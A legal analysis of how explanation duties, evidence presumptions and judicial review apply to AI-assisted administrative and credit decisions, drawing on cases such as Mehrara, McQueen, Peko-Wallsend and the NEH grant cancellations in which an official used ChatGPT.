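A lender that uses a scoring formula can calculate the reasons. One method in the commentary compares the applicant's points for each factor with the average for applicants who only just passed. The invented example below has a pass mark of 140.

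| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of those who just passed | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time in job | 10 | 35 | 25 | 30 | 20 |
| Card balances | 20 | 38 | 18 | 45 | 25 |
| Age of car | 15 | 20 | 5 | 25 | 10 |
| Payment history | 60 | 52 | None | 65 | 5 |
| Total | 105 | 145 | | 165 | |

By this method, the main reasons are her time in her job and her card balances, in that order. The commentary also accepts a comparison with all applicants, which reverses the order. So the main reason depends on which comparison is used, even when the formula is fully visible.

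The principal reasons can also differ from the factors that would have changed the result on their own. Raising her points for time in job to 35 would bring her total to 130, and raising her points for card balances to 38 would bring it to 123, but she would fail either way. Raising both would bring her total to 148, and she would get the loan. A lender can work this out in seconds because the formula contains every factor and its points.

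A language model has no such column of points, so a lender using the model to assess loan applications would have to infer the factors by testing which inputs the model relied on. Copying the model's own explanation into a refusal letter could break the rule.

Regulation B doesn't fit such a model well. It calls every method of assessment other than a statistically sound scoring system "judgmental", and for judgmental systems the commentary refers to factors that the person making the decision actually reviewed. If a model produced the refusal and an employee only approved it, she might have reviewed nothing but the model's draft. The sensible reading is that the lender must still give the reasons that produced the refusal, since otherwise it could avoid the rule by using software it doesn't understand.

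The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau stated in a 2022 circular that using a complex algorithm does not excuse a lender from giving specific reasons. In a second circular in 2023, it warned lenders against picking the nearest entry from a sample list when that entry does not describe the real reason. The bureau withdrew dozens of guidance documents in May 2025, but the duty to give specific reasons comes from Regulation B and its commentary, not from the guidance. The changes to Regulation B that the bureau proposed in November 2025 concerned discrimination and special lending programmes rather than refusal notices.

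The regulation also requires lenders to keep consumer credit applications, and the recorded information they used to evaluate them, for 25 months after notifying the applicant of the decision. That period is about four times the AI Act's minimum, and the requirement covers the evidence itself. Lenders do not have to record how much each item mattered. The rule applies only to credit, so it does not help the permit applicant.

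### What would have led to a different result

In February 2025 the EU Court of Justice interpreted a broader right in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. In *Dun and Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), a mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check, and she wanted to know how the credit agency had reached its assessment.

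The court held that she could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles the agency actually applied to her data. The explanation had to be concise and intelligible, so a complex formula would not be enough. The court suggested that the agency might tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result. If the agency considered some of the information a trade secret, it had to submit that information to the data protection authority or a court, which would weigh the agency's interests against hers.

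That suggestion comes close to requiring a statement about reliance. Producing one takes a short calculation for a scoring formula, but something like the removal test for a language model, and the result of that test may be a probability. "With your employer's letter, the chance of a refusal would have been 70 per cent instead of 90" is truthful but would baffle many applicants. An explanation limited to the data the system took into account could also omit a letter that never reached the model. The applicant would learn that the model hadn't received it only if the office listed everything the model did receive.

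The GDPR right covers decisions based solely on automated processing, so the immigration office would argue that it doesn't apply because an official signed the refusal. But in a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the court treated a credit score as itself an automated decision where a lender "draws strongly" on it. If the official signed a draft after two minutes, the applicant could argue that the same reasoning applies to the model's recommendation. That argument would be harder to make about a case summary with no recommendation.

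Article 86 of the AI Act partly fills this gap, because it does not require the decision to be solely automated. It covers decisions that a deployer bases on the output of most systems in Annex III, if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or rights. That person can demand a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it, and EU or national law can make exceptions. It will probably be of little use until the high-risk rules for these systems start in December 2027.

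The permit applicant could use Article 86 to find out that a model had drafted the assessment, which would be useful if nobody had told her. But "main elements of the decision" is weaker than "factors actually considered or scored". The office might answer that the model drafted an assessment from her documents and that her ties to home were weak. Both statements could be true even though the letter was among the passages the software left out.

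### The English presumption about computers

The office may rely on its log in court, and the applicant may claim that the log is wrong. Under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, English criminal courts could not admit a computer record unless the party relying on it showed that the computer had been working properly. In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended repealing the section, and Parliament did so in a 1999 Act, with effect from 2000. The Law Gazette presents the repeal as a success for the Post Office. Courts now presume that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary.

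Mayer Brown (2025), a law firm, reports that between 1999 and 2015 courts convicted more than 900 subpostmasters, who run local post offices, using evidence from the Post Office's Horizon accounting software. The software turned out to be faulty. There had been 90 convictions in the previous 11 years. The comparison can't show how many convictions the presumption caused, because the Post Office was introducing Horizon in the same period.

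Post Office Scandal's *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers* reports that, to its author's knowledge, nobody ever quoted the presumption of computer reliability in a case involving a subpostmaster. The presumption may still have mattered, because a prosecutor who doesn't have to prove that the software works has little reason to investigate it, and a defendant without access to the software can hardly prove that it is faulty.

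It is less clear whether the presumption would apply to the permit applicant's challenge, which would be a civil case. *The legal rule that computers are presumed to be operating correctly* (Bentham's Gaze) describes it as a general rule in the courts of England and Wales, but Mayer Brown points out that Parliament repealed the civil equivalent of section 69 in 1995 and that no presumption replaced it. A civil judge might still accept an unchallenged log because nothing casts doubt on it.

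Either way, "working correctly" is a poor test for an AI system. The software that ranked the letter's key passage 23rd and sent only 20 passages to the model did what its programmers intended. In their response to the government's consultation, the Probable Futures researchers call both section 69 and the presumption outdated for systems whose outputs rest on probabilities. It would be reasonable to presume that the logging software copied the 20 passages correctly, unless there is evidence of a fault, but that presumption could not establish that "limited evidence of ties" was a sound conclusion.

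### Reform through court rules

The UK government's call for evidence on the presumption closed in April 2025. In February 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer, proposed bringing back section 69. Her amendment, which she later redrafted, would have required prosecutors to give a reasonable demonstration that the hardware and software were reliable (Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026). In the March debate, also on Parallel Parliament, Baroness Kidron asked how someone harmed by a computer fault could prove it without proper access to the system, a problem the permit applicant also faces.

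Ministers chose a narrower approach, using the rules of criminal procedure. The minutes of the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *Meeting on Friday 1st May, 2026* (2026) record its concern that requiring proof in every case that a computer had worked correctly would have severe consequences. That concern is reasonable, because nearly every prosecution now involves phone records, emails or bank data. The committee approved amendments for ministers to discuss with the peers who had taken part in the debate.

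The proposed amendments are meant to promote compliance with two existing sections of the Criminal Justice Act 2003. One, section 129, requires proof that information supplied by a person was accurate if a computer's statement depends on it. But it does not affect the presumption that a mechanical device was properly set, which remains in place. Better compliance might expose a clerk's typing error, but it would do much less to expose faulty software like Horizon. The committee's next set of changes, *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026*, did not alter the part on hearsay, where the committee had proposed the amendments.

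As a compromise, the law could require the party that controls a system to disclose the system's known faults and relevant logs when someone raises a specific doubt. This would spare prosecutors from having to certify every phone record and the applicant from having to prove a fault in software she has never seen.

### Proposed Rule 707

US federal courts allow a party to authenticate a computer's output by showing that the process produces an accurate result. Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 would also apply the stricter standard for expert testimony to AI output presented without an expert, if the same conclusion from a human would count as expert opinion. The party would have to show that the output is based on sufficient facts or data and comes from reliable methods, reliably applied to the case.

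The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) decided in May not to recommend action on the proposed rule yet, after a public comment period that ended in February 2026. It rewrote the draft to cover "artificial intelligence" instead of all "machine-generated" evidence, and planned to consult technology experts in the autumn. Under the revised text, a party would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, though a court could accept other proof in exceptional circumstances. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that any version was more than three years from taking effect.

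Some commenters argued that courts did not need the rule because there was no problem to solve yet. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association replied that parties already present AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases.

The revised draft would give organisations a reason to keep better logs without requiring them to. Its explanatory note tells judges to consider what records a system keeps, what it deletes and whether anyone can reproduce or audit the output. A company that kept only the final recommendation might find it harder to use that recommendation in court.

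In the permit case, the rule could apply if the office offered the model's assessment as evidence that the applicant's ties were weak. A log showing which 20 passages the software sent to the model would probably need only authentication, because it records an event and expresses no expert opinion. But the rule would govern federal trials, whereas US courts usually review an agency's decision on the agency's own file.

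The draft does not always require an explanation of how the system reached a result. The note advises judges to exclude most output that nobody can explain, but allows it if an expert describes the system's training and presents validation studies with a low error rate. A system that was right in 98 of 100 sample cases could pass that test even if nobody could tell which documents influenced its conclusion in the case before the court.

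## The legal presumption that the whole file was considered

If the applicant challenges her refusal in court, she may have to prove that the official overlooked document 31, because of the presumption that the official considered the whole file. Canadian courts apply this presumption, and American courts apply a similar rule to some decisions. Pointing out that the refusal never mentions the letter is often not enough.

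Canadian judges usually trace the presumption to *Florea*, a 1993 decision of the Federal Court of Appeal. In *Thavaratnam v. Canada (Citizenship and Immigration)* (2022), the Federal Court confirmed that an officer need not refer to all the evidence, and a 2023 judgment cites both cases for the presumption. It covers only whether the officer considered the evidence, so an applicant can still argue that the refusal is unreasonable in light of that evidence. Administrative Law Matters' *Reviewing the Use of Artificial Intelligence* describes a 2024 study permit case in which the court found a refusal unreasonable because it contradicted detailed evidence from the applicants.

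### Why courts presume it

Refusals would be very long if officials had to discuss every document. At 100 words for each of the 40 documents, the permit refusal would run to 4,000 words, many of them about undisputed papers such as a copy of the passport. An official could also protect herself by attaching a list of all 40, but the list wouldn't prove that she had considered them.

Courts also presume that officials do their duty. The Federal Circuit, a US appeal court, relied partly on this presumption in *Gonzales v. West* (2000), a case about veterans' benefits. In 1984 the Department of Veterans Affairs gave Richard Gonzales a 30 per cent disability rating for post-traumatic stress disorder. Twelve years later he tried to reopen the decision because it did not discuss a medical report from 1984. A regulation required the department to base such decisions on a "review of the entire evidence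 of record", and he argued that this meant analysing and discussing that evidence.

The court disagreed. It held that courts must presume the department reviewed everything on record unless there is specific evidence to the contrary, and that the department does not have to prove it did. Gonzales objected that veterans would then have no assurance that anyone had considered the evidence in their favour. The court replied, "Then so be it", because only the head of the department could change the regulation. In a later case, a veteran argued that he should get the benefit of the doubt when it was unclear whether the appeals board had considered the whole record. The Federal Circuit found no legal error in the decision against him, and noted that the lower court had found as a fact that the board considered all the medical evidence.

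Judges also apply the presumption because they do not want to question officials about how they think. The leading American cases began with the U.S. Supreme Court's *Morgan v. United States* (1936). The Secretary of Agriculture had capped what agents could charge for selling livestock at the Kansas City stockyards. The agents alleged that he had signed the order without hearing or reading any of the evidence, and knew about the case only from talking to his staff. The government replied that courts should presume officials to be conscientious, and that agencies could be paralysed if their members had to testify about how carefully they had considered each case. The court still held that the agents were entitled to prove their allegations.

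The dispute returned to the Supreme Court in *United States v. Morgan* (1941), after the agents' lawyers questioned the Secretary at trial about how he had studied the record and which subordinates he had consulted. The court held that he should not have been questioned, because an official's mental processes are protected from such inquiry, as a judge's are. Canada has a comparable rule, deliberative secrecy, which according to Administrative Law Matters shields a decision-maker's internal deliberations unless there is some reason to suspect they were unlawful.

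Under the 1936 and 1941 rulings, a challenger may prove that the official ignored the evidence, but usually can't question the official, who is the only person who knows. That makes other records more valuable. A log showing that nobody opened document 31 records what happened on the office's computer system, so a court could consider it without asking the official what she was thinking.

### When silence counts against the office

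Canadian courts can infer that an agency overlooked evidence it didn't mention, and they may be more willing to do so the more important that evidence is. The main authority is *Cepeda-Gutierrez*, a 1998 judgment that Meurrens on Immigration's *Considering the Evidence in its Entirety* calls one of the most frequently cited immigration decisions. In a passage quoted by Alexi, a legal research service, Justice Evans wrote that an agency's "burden of explanation increases with the relevance of the evidence" to the disputed facts. A general statement that the agency considered everything is not enough if the omitted evidence directly contradicts its finding. A court is also more likely to infer that the agency overlooked evidence against its conclusion if the agency describes the supporting evidence in some detail.

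This helps the applicant, but the wording of the refusal matters too. If the official had written "the applicant has no job to return to", document 31 would directly contradict her. "Limited evidence of ties to home country" is harder to contradict, because an official could read the letter, give it little weight and still call the evidence limited. Vague standard wording therefore gives an office some protection under *Cepeda-Gutierrez*, which is perverse because the rule is about explaining decisions.

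Claimants can lose even with a good argument. In a 2005 refugee case that Alexi also quotes, the judge said the claimant's lawyer had made a well-supported argument but held that the claimant had not rebutted the *Florea* presumption.

The wording of a decision can be enough to rebut the presumption. The Federal Court of Canada (2025) ruled on the case of Tsegereda Wigebral, who had asked not to be deported to Italy because she and her children faced racial abuse there. Her son turned 18 while the request was pending, so the immigration department told him to file his own application. He did so on 8 April 2024, and the official record contained his application, stamped as received that day. But on 26 April an officer refused the family, writing that they had sent a statement from the mother "and no additional submissions".

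The government's lawyer suggested that the papers might not have reached the officer in time. The judge called this pure speculation and added that it made little difference whether the officer had missed the application, disregarded it or never received it. The ruling is useful to the permit applicant, who doesn't know whether the software dropped her letter or the official skipped it. On this approach, she would have to prove only that the decision was made without the letter.

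She would also have to show that the letter might have affected the decision. The government argued that the son's application repeated his mother's and would have changed nothing. The judge found new material in it, including the son's own account of abuse and evidence on whether the Italian authorities protect victims of racist crimes, and refused to guess what the officer would have decided. So a Canadian applicant may not need to prove that her letter would have reversed the refusal, something that even thousands of replays might not establish.

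### The presumption in numbers

Invented figures can show why an official's failure to mention a document matters more in some cases than in others, although courts do not calculate probabilities when they apply the presumption. Suppose officials consider a document like the employer's letter in 95 of 100 cases. Suppose also that they leave it out of their reasons 40 per cent of the time when they have considered it, and always when they have not.

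Of the 95 refusals in which the official considered the letter, 38 don't mention it. The five in which the official didn't consider it don't mention it either. The official therefore considered the letter in 38 of the 43 refusals that don't mention it, or 88 per cent, so a court that presumed the letter was considered would usually be right.

In general, if p is the probability that the official considered the document before anyone reads the refusal, and s is the probability that she would leave out a document she had considered, the probability after a silent refusal is

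p × s / (p × s + 1 − p)

The value of s depends on how important the document is. An official who has read a decisive letter will nearly always mention it, if only to explain why it did not persuade her. If she would omit it only 5 per cent of the time, the result falls from 88 to about 49 per cent. By the same logic, *Cepeda-Gutierrez* allows a court to infer more readily that unmentioned evidence was overlooked when that evidence is important.

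The value of p depends on how the office works. If the official could have opened the file but decided from a case summary that left out the letter, a starting figure of 60 per cent might be more reasonable than 95.

| Chance she considered the letter, before anyone reads the refusal | After silence, if she would leave it out 40% of the time | After silence, if she would leave it out 5% of the time |
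|---|---|---|
| 95% | 88% | 49% |
| 60% | 38% | 7% |

If the starting probability that the official considered the letter is 95 per cent, her silence about it makes it more likely than not that she overlooked it only if the chance of her leaving out a letter she had considered is below about 5.3 per cent. If the starting probability is 60 per cent, the threshold rises to about 67 per cent, so silence about even a fairly ordinary document would be enough to suggest that she overlooked it. In practice, the applicant's case may therefore depend more on proving that the official used a defective summary than on showing how important the letter was.

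*Gonzales* is hard to reconcile with this arithmetic. The court gave no weight to silence alone, which is sound as a matter of probability only if officials mention documents they have considered no more often than documents they have not. The ruling is easier to defend as an interpretation of a regulation that required a review but not a discussion.

The calculation also assumes that an official never mentions a document she has not considered, and AI drafts make that less likely to be true. If the model's draft describes the letter and she signs the draft without reading it, the refusal will mention evidence that no person considered. Suppose officials mention the letter in 60 per cent of cases when they have considered it, and in 30 per cent when they have not, because the AI draft included it. If the chance that the official considered the letter starts at 60 per cent, as before, a mention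 raises it only to 75 per cent.

### Deciding from a summary

Officials relied on summaries long before language models existed, and courts have mostly allowed it. In the 1936 *Morgan* case, the order stated that the Secretary had given the entire record careful consideration. The U.S. Supreme Court refused to treat that statement as conclusive, because an official could then satisfy any legal condition by asserting that he had met it. The Court held that "the one who decides must hear", but it allowed an examiner to take the evidence and "competent subordinates" to sift and analyse it, provided that the deciding officer considered and appraised the evidence that justified the decision.

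The court did not say how much sifting was too much. When the dispute came back in 1938, the agents' lawyers told the U.S. Supreme Court that the analysis must not be one-sided, and that subordinates must present both readings when the evidence allowed two. This was one party's argument, but it would be a good standard for an AI summary. The court held the order void because the Secretary had not allowed the full hearing that the law required. The *Morgan* rule may not help the permit applicant, because it rests on a statute that required such a hearing, and the court distinguished that process from ordinary executive decisions.

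In Australia, the leading case concerned a summary that left out a uranium deposit. According to *Minister for Aboriginal Affairs v Peko-Wallsend Ltd*, a case note in the Federal Law Review, the mining company Peko-Wallsend and its partners had found a rich deposit called Ranger 68 in the Northern Territory, in an area where an Aboriginal group claimed land. At the public inquiry, the company's witness was vague about the deposit's location. His answers suggested that most of it was outside the land the inquiry later recommended granting, when it was actually inside.

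After the inquiry reported, the company told the minister the true location. A new minister took over, then a third after a change of government. The third minister's department gave him a summary that mentioned neither Ranger 68 nor the company's letters, and he approved the grant. In 1986 the High Court of Australia unanimously ruled against him. The law required him to consider the harm a grant would do to others, and the judges held that he therefore had to consider the company's correction, which was already in his department's files.

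The omission mattered because the material missing from the summary was significant. Justice Mason explained that a court will not overturn a decision if the minister missed only something too insignificant to have affected it. Justice Brennan wrote that a decision-maker must bring to mind the "salient facts" but need not know every detail. The permit applicant would therefore have to show that the official was legally required to consider evidence of her ties to home, and that a promise of her job back was too important to leave out.

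In 2005, England's Court of Appeal upheld ministers' ban on kava-kava, a herbal remedy for anxiety, after a trade association complained that they had not known about certain research. *National Association of Health Stores and Another*, an online digest of the case, reports that the minister's personal ignorance of the research did not invalidate the ban. But the court rejected the idea that ministers may decide in ignorance of material facts so long as their officials know them, according to Casemine's *National Association of Health Stores & Anor*.

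In both Australia and England, a decision is at risk if nobody tells the minister a fact he is legally bound to consider. The two countries seem to disagree about whether officials' knowledge counts as the minister's. Australian courts treat it as his, while the English court refused to. This difference rarely matters to someone whose evidence never reached the minister. In *Peko-Wallsend*, the department's knowledge counted against the minister, because he could not plead ignorance of a letter in his own files.

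The High Court of Australia went further in *Minister for Immigration, Citizenship and Multicultural Affairs v McQueen* (2024). Joseph McQueen, an American citizen, had lost his Australian visa and asked the minister to restore it. He and his supporters sent letters, course certificates, medical information and a parole board decision, which together with other material came to 213 pages. The minister read only a 13-page summary by his department and 15 pages of draft reasons. He signed the draft, which stated that he had considered McQueen's representations and documents. The proof of his decision was a photograph of the signed page in a ring binder.

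Two lower courts found that the minister had not read the documents, and the High Court declined to accept the statement in the draft as accurate. McQueen had therefore proved that the minister had not read them, which most applicants cannot do, but he still lost because all seven judges held that the minister could rely on a summary. Five of them required the summary to be accurate and to give "a full account of the essential content".

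McQueen's lawyers pointed out that the minister might have formed a different impression from reading McQueen's own handwritten account of what he had learned from prison and how much his children meant to him. The court agreed that this was possible but regarded such matters as elaboration or detail. McQueen had not identified any representation that the summary left out. Two judges added that anyone challenging a decision must identify what was missing and show that it was important enough for its omission to amount to a failure to consider the representations.

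This permission has limits. The High Court of Australia noted earlier rulings that a summary may not be appropriate if it weakens the force of an argument, and that a minister advised in the summary to read a document must consider whether to do so. Parliament can also require a minister to read the originals. *McQueen* concerned ministers, who have departments to help them. A court might expect more reading from an official whose job is to decide individual cases.

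### Do AI summaries weaken the presumption?

The argument against applying the presumption unchanged is that it depends on how people read. An official who leafs through a paper file will at least see a letter from an employer, even if she reads it carelessly. If a colleague summarizes the file for her, the colleague has usually opened the documents and can be asked about them. It is therefore reasonable to presume that somebody considered document 31.

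If software drops a letter before the model writes the summary, perhaps nobody in the office has read it. The official can then act in good faith without knowing about the letter. Her honesty is therefore poor evidence that she considered it, although honesty is one of the main reasons for the presumption. The same software fault can affect thousands of files, whereas a careless clerk's mistakes affect only the files she handles.

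Australian law treats the department's knowledge as the minister's because officials bring their collective knowledge and experience to the decision, a reason *McQueen* quotes from the English judge Lord Diplock. If only software has processed a letter, no official has learned anything from it. A court could still treat the tool as part of the department, which would often help the applicant because the department's mistakes count as the minister's.

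The reply is that the presumption only determines who has to prove what, and doesn't mean that officials read everything. If the office had to prove in every case that its official had considered every document, it would need to justify thousands of refusals in which nobody has identified a mistake. The applicant can still rebut the presumption, and AI may make this easier because a system can log which documents it opened, while a paper file keeps no record of which ones the official opened.

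That reply is convincing only if the applicant can get the evidence. McQueen could compare the department's summary with his own letters, but an asylum seeker in Britain can't make that comparison because she never receives the AI summary of her interview. Courts may also refuse to order disclosure, as one did for an officer's working notes in the 2024 study permit case. An applicant who has to name the missing fact without seeing the summary can do so only by luck.

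A court could solve most of this without abandoning the presumption. Once the applicant points to an important document that the refusal does not mention, the office would have to disclose whether its official used a summary and, if so, produce the summary and the record of what she opened. If the office did not comply, the court would stop presuming that she had considered the document. The *National Association of Health Stores* court took a similar view of paper briefings. It said it would have required the briefing itself if the parties had not accepted the government's description of the advice to the minister, because a court often reads a document differently from an honest witness. Producing a stored summary takes a clerk a few minutes, and the official would not have to testify about what she was thinking.

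## How courts have treated software-assisted decisions

If software arranged what the official saw, the permit applicant could argue that a court should not presume the official considered document 31. Since 2023, several applicants have made versions of this argument in Canada's Federal Court about a tool much simpler than a language model. Some won because the officer's reasons were poor, but none won by proving what the software had done. In a New York case about cancelled grants, the challengers obtained an official's ChatGPT prompts and the answers, which became some of their best evidence.

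### What Chinook shows an officer

Canada's immigration department developed the tool, called Chinook, in 2018 to handle a growing number of applications for temporary visas and permits. It runs in Excel and displays information from the department's case management system, which spreads each application over several screens. Battista (2024), in *Mehrara v. Canada (Citizenship and Immigration)*, describes two of its modules. Module 3 sorts details such as age and marital status into columns. Module 4, where the officer makes the decision, offers ready-made reasons for refusal that the officer can adapt to the applicant. Officers can open the applicant's documents while using the spreadsheet.

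Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada's *Chinook Development and Implementation in Decision-Making* (2024), a briefing for a parliamentary committee, states that Chinook uses no AI, contains no decision-making algorithms and neither makes nor recommends decisions. The department also denies that officers review applications less thoroughly because of the tool. In a sample study from December 2020, it measured an efficiency gain of 18 to 30 per cent, which amounts to 15 to 23 per cent less time per application if efficiency means applications per hour. The department credits faster systems. This is plausible because shorter waits for screens to load would save time without reducing what officers read, but the figure can't show whether officers also read less.

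The denial seems accurate for the spreadsheet itself, but Chinook may display warnings that came from other software. One module shows officers "indicators", which flag a trend or a factor of concern. The department says experienced officers write them. According to evidence in *Mehrara*, some indicators may originate in a separate tool that scans every incoming temporary application for patterns linked to past problems such as misrepresentation. Algorithms find those patterns in the department's old cases. According to the same evidence, there is a firewall between that tool and Chinook, along with a process to guard against bias.

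Officers can type working notes into Chinook, which a user manual compares to a "post-it note", but the notes are not kept. The department says that Chinook stores no data, to avoid creating a new database of personal information, and that officers record every decision in the case management system. Battista describes the same practice as the "systematic daily deletion" of everything the tool generates.

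### The cases of 2023

*Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making* (Karas and Asadi, 2026) traces the early cases. In *Haghshenas*, the applicant argued that the immigration department had used AI, through Chinook, to refuse his work permit. Justice Brown found on the evidence that a visa officer had made the decision. He held that whether a decision is reasonable does not depend on whether AI was involved.

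The applicant in *Raja* argued that Chinook made the process unfair because it could extract information and generate notes faster than an officer working in the traditional way. Justice Ahmed rejected the argument because the applicant had no evidence that the tool had caused the officer to miss a key consideration.

The department reads *Haghshenas* as confirming that an officer's use of Chinook is "irrelevant". Karas and Asadi read it more narrowly. In their view, a general objection to the tool fails, but an applicant can still win by connecting the tool to a specific error. Two other judgments from 2023 support the narrower reading.

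In *Safarian*, the officer's notes refusing a study permit consisted largely of standard wording that Chinook appeared to have generated. Justice Grammond did not object to standard wording itself, since many applications fail for the same reasons. But he required the officer to have thought about the facts of the case and to give reasons that a court could follow. He set the refusal aside because the officer's reasons were illogical.

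*Khosravi*, which Grammond also decided, comes closest to the permit applicant's complaint. The applicant in that case had explained her study plan and change of career in some detail, and the officer's reasons barely responded to her explanation. Grammond noted that the officer had used Chinook but did not find that it had caused the error. According to Karas and Asadi, he accepted that a decision may be unreasonable if a tool gives the officer a truncated view of the application. The permit applicant would rely on that point, because the official read only the model's draft and so had a truncated view of the application. But in *Khosravi* the court could see the fault in the reasons and did not need to establish what the officer had seen.

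### Mehrara and the missing spreadsheet

Fatemah Mehrara, a 38-year-old Iranian trained in chemical engineering, had a place on a master's programme in management at a Canadian university. She had run a production workshop until the pandemic stopped it, and her study plan described how the programme would help her start another. An officer refused her a study permit, partly because the officer thought her ties to Iran would weaken if her son came with her, although her spouse was staying in Iran. The officer also saw no "logical progression" in her studies and career.

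Battista set the refusal aside in October 2024. The officer had not explained why travelling with one close relative and leaving another behind would make Mehrara less likely to return. A court had pointed out in an earlier case that such reasoning would exclude everyone who brings a family member. The officer's doubts about Mehrara's career also contradicted specific evidence in the study plan, and the officer gave no reason for preferring her own conclusion.

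Mehrara's lawyers also asked the court to drop the presumption of full consideration in every case processed with Chinook. The officer's case notes included the line "File processed with the assistance of Chinook 3+", and the lawyers argued that a tool that organises and summarises information makes it more likely that an officer has not seen everything. They also estimated how little time the officer had had for the file. Battista refused the request. The estimate rested on untested assumptions, and the department disputed it.

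He added, citing *Cepeda-Gutierrez*, that the presumption should not be hard to rebut when the evidence is important. In paragraph 47, he wrote that an applicant does not need the officer's whole file, because the "presence or absence of an analysis of relevant evidence" in the reasons is enough to show whether the officer considered that evidence. This test is lenient for applicants when the reasons do not mention their main document.

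The lawyers' other request was for the working notes, the risk indicators and the Chinook spreadsheet. A court rule requires the visa office to send the judge all relevant documents in its possession. Mehrara had not filed a motion for this material, because the department had already deleted it. Battista decided the point as if she had, and held that the department did not have to produce any of it:

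- The working notes recorded passing thoughts, while a court reviews the reasons that an officer finally gives. Judicial review would become unworkable if courts received every earlier thought as well.
- The file recorded "N/A" for risk indicators, and the officer testified under cross-examination that she did not know what they were.
- Apart from working notes, the spreadsheet contained only information that was also in the case management system.

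His main reason was that relevance depends on what the applicant alleges. Mehrara's essential complaint was that the refusal did not match her evidence, and the court could test that using only her evidence and the refusal. But he warned in paragraph 69 that daily deletion "may not reflect best practice", because the deleted material could matter in other cases, particularly those with risk indicators.

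### What the deleted notes could have shown

The ruling did not harm Mehrara, because she did not need the notes to win, but the permit applicant might need them. If an official had typed "no employer letter" while working on the file, that would be strong evidence that the official had not seen document 31. "Employer letter, undated" would show that the official knew about it. Battista calls working notes evidence of an officer's thought process and only marginally relevant. That view is reasonable if the dispute is about the quality of the reasons, but much less convincing if it is about what the officer saw.

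The court record can also fail to show the problem. Battista cites two earlier cases in which judges set decisions aside because a document the applicant had submitted was missing from the record the office sent to court, so nobody could tell whether it had reached the decision-maker. That rule helps the permit applicant if the office lost her letter, but not if the letter was in the file and the software left it out of what the official read, because the office will then send the court a complete file.

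Under *Mehrara*, an applicant can demand the tool's records only if she alleges an error connected with the tool, and she can't do that until she knows the office has refused her. An office that deletes these records every day will usually have destroyed them by then.

As a partial remedy, Battista wrote that if a request for records produces nothing, the court should consider the absence of relevant information when deciding whether the refusal is justified and transparent. He quoted another judge, David Stratas, who warned that withholding the documents behind a decision raises "the spectre of immunization". An applicant could build a good argument on this, but she would first have to persuade a judge that information she has never seen was relevant.

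Outside experts can't easily establish what a software tool showed the officers who used it. To explain Chinook, Mehrara's lawyers filed 1,105 pages from William Tao, an immigration lawyer who studies automation in government. Battista admitted the document but gave no weight to its many passages of argument. Even Tao did not know whether the tool still showed officers information about historical trends.

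Administrative Law Matters concludes that access-to-information requests and changes to legislation are better ways than judicial review to find out how a government uses technology. Requests may reveal how a tool works in general, but they can't recover a deleted spreadsheet. The department also withholds the keywords in its indicators, saying that releasing them could encourage fraud.

*Mehrara* should not settle whether an office must produce AI-written case summaries. Battista relied on evidence that Chinook, "at least in its current iteration", does not influence officers by "reworking or making characterizations about the evidence". A language model that condenses 40 documents both reworks and characterizes the evidence. A court could therefore accept his view of Chinook, a spreadsheet that rearranges data, and still order an office to produce the AI-written summary its official read.

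### When a mismatch is enough

The permit applicant can compare the refusal with the evidence she submitted. Whether this comparison reveals the error depends on what went wrong.

| What happened | Can she show it from her evidence and the refusal? |
|---|---|
| The official never saw the letter and wrote that she "has no job to return to" | Yes, because the letter contradicts the statement |
| The official never saw the letter and wrote "limited evidence of ties" | Perhaps, if she can persuade the court that the letter was too important to leave out |
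| The official signed a draft that describes the letter accurately, without opening the letter | No, because the refusal appears to show that she considered it |
| A warning that the applicant never saw influenced the official | No, because the warning is not among her documents and the refusal may not mention it |

Mehrara's complaint about her career belonged in the first row, or close to it. But we can't tell from a mismatch alone what caused it. Battista ordered a different officer to decide Mehrara's applications again, which is a good remedy for one officer's carelessness but not for a fault in the software. If the permit office's search tool ranks the letter's key passage 23rd again, a second official may receive the same draft and sign the same refusal, and the court will have spent months on the case without finding the fault.

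### Notes sent with refusal letters

Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada now gives refused applicants more of the officer's reasoning without being asked. According to its *Explaining application refusals* (2025), the department has sent the officer's decision note with the refusal letter for most temporary applications since 29 July 2025 and most permanent residence applications since 26 May 2026. The exceptions include electronic travel authorisations and applications on humanitarian grounds.

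An officer's notes can change what an applicant has to dispute. The Federal Court described a foreign worker whose March 2023 refusal letter gave three reasons, though the notes showed that the officer had relied on only one. An applicant with only the letter would have had to answer the other two as well.

The notes are limited evidence of what an officer considered. The officer writes them to explain the refusal, so they are a fuller statement of her reasons, not a log of what she opened. The department says that an indicator that influenced the officer would appear in the case notes, but it may remove parts of the notes to protect secure or private information, and the indicator could be among those parts. The department therefore tells people who go to court to state that they have not received the reasons, even if they have a decision note, so that the court can request the complete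 version.

### ChatGPT and 1,400 cancelled grants

McMahon (2026) had a much fuller record in *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*. In April 2025 the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a US agency that funds research, books and archives, cancelled more than 1,400 grants worth over $100 million, the largest mass cancellation in its history. Scholarly associations and individual writers sued. According to the American Historical Association (2026), one of the plaintiffs, McMahon ruled for them on every count on 7 May 2026. She held that the cancellations violated the First Amendment and the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, and that the officials who made them had no legal authority to do so.

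Those officials, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, belonged to DOGE. NEH staff had rated grants by how closely they related to subjects the new administration opposed, including diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). Fox took grants that the staff had marked as not applicable and pasted their short descriptions into ChatGPT with the question "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He told it to begin with yes or no and to explain in fewer than 120 characters. He did not define DEI, and he acknowledged that he was unsure how ChatGPT interpreted the term.

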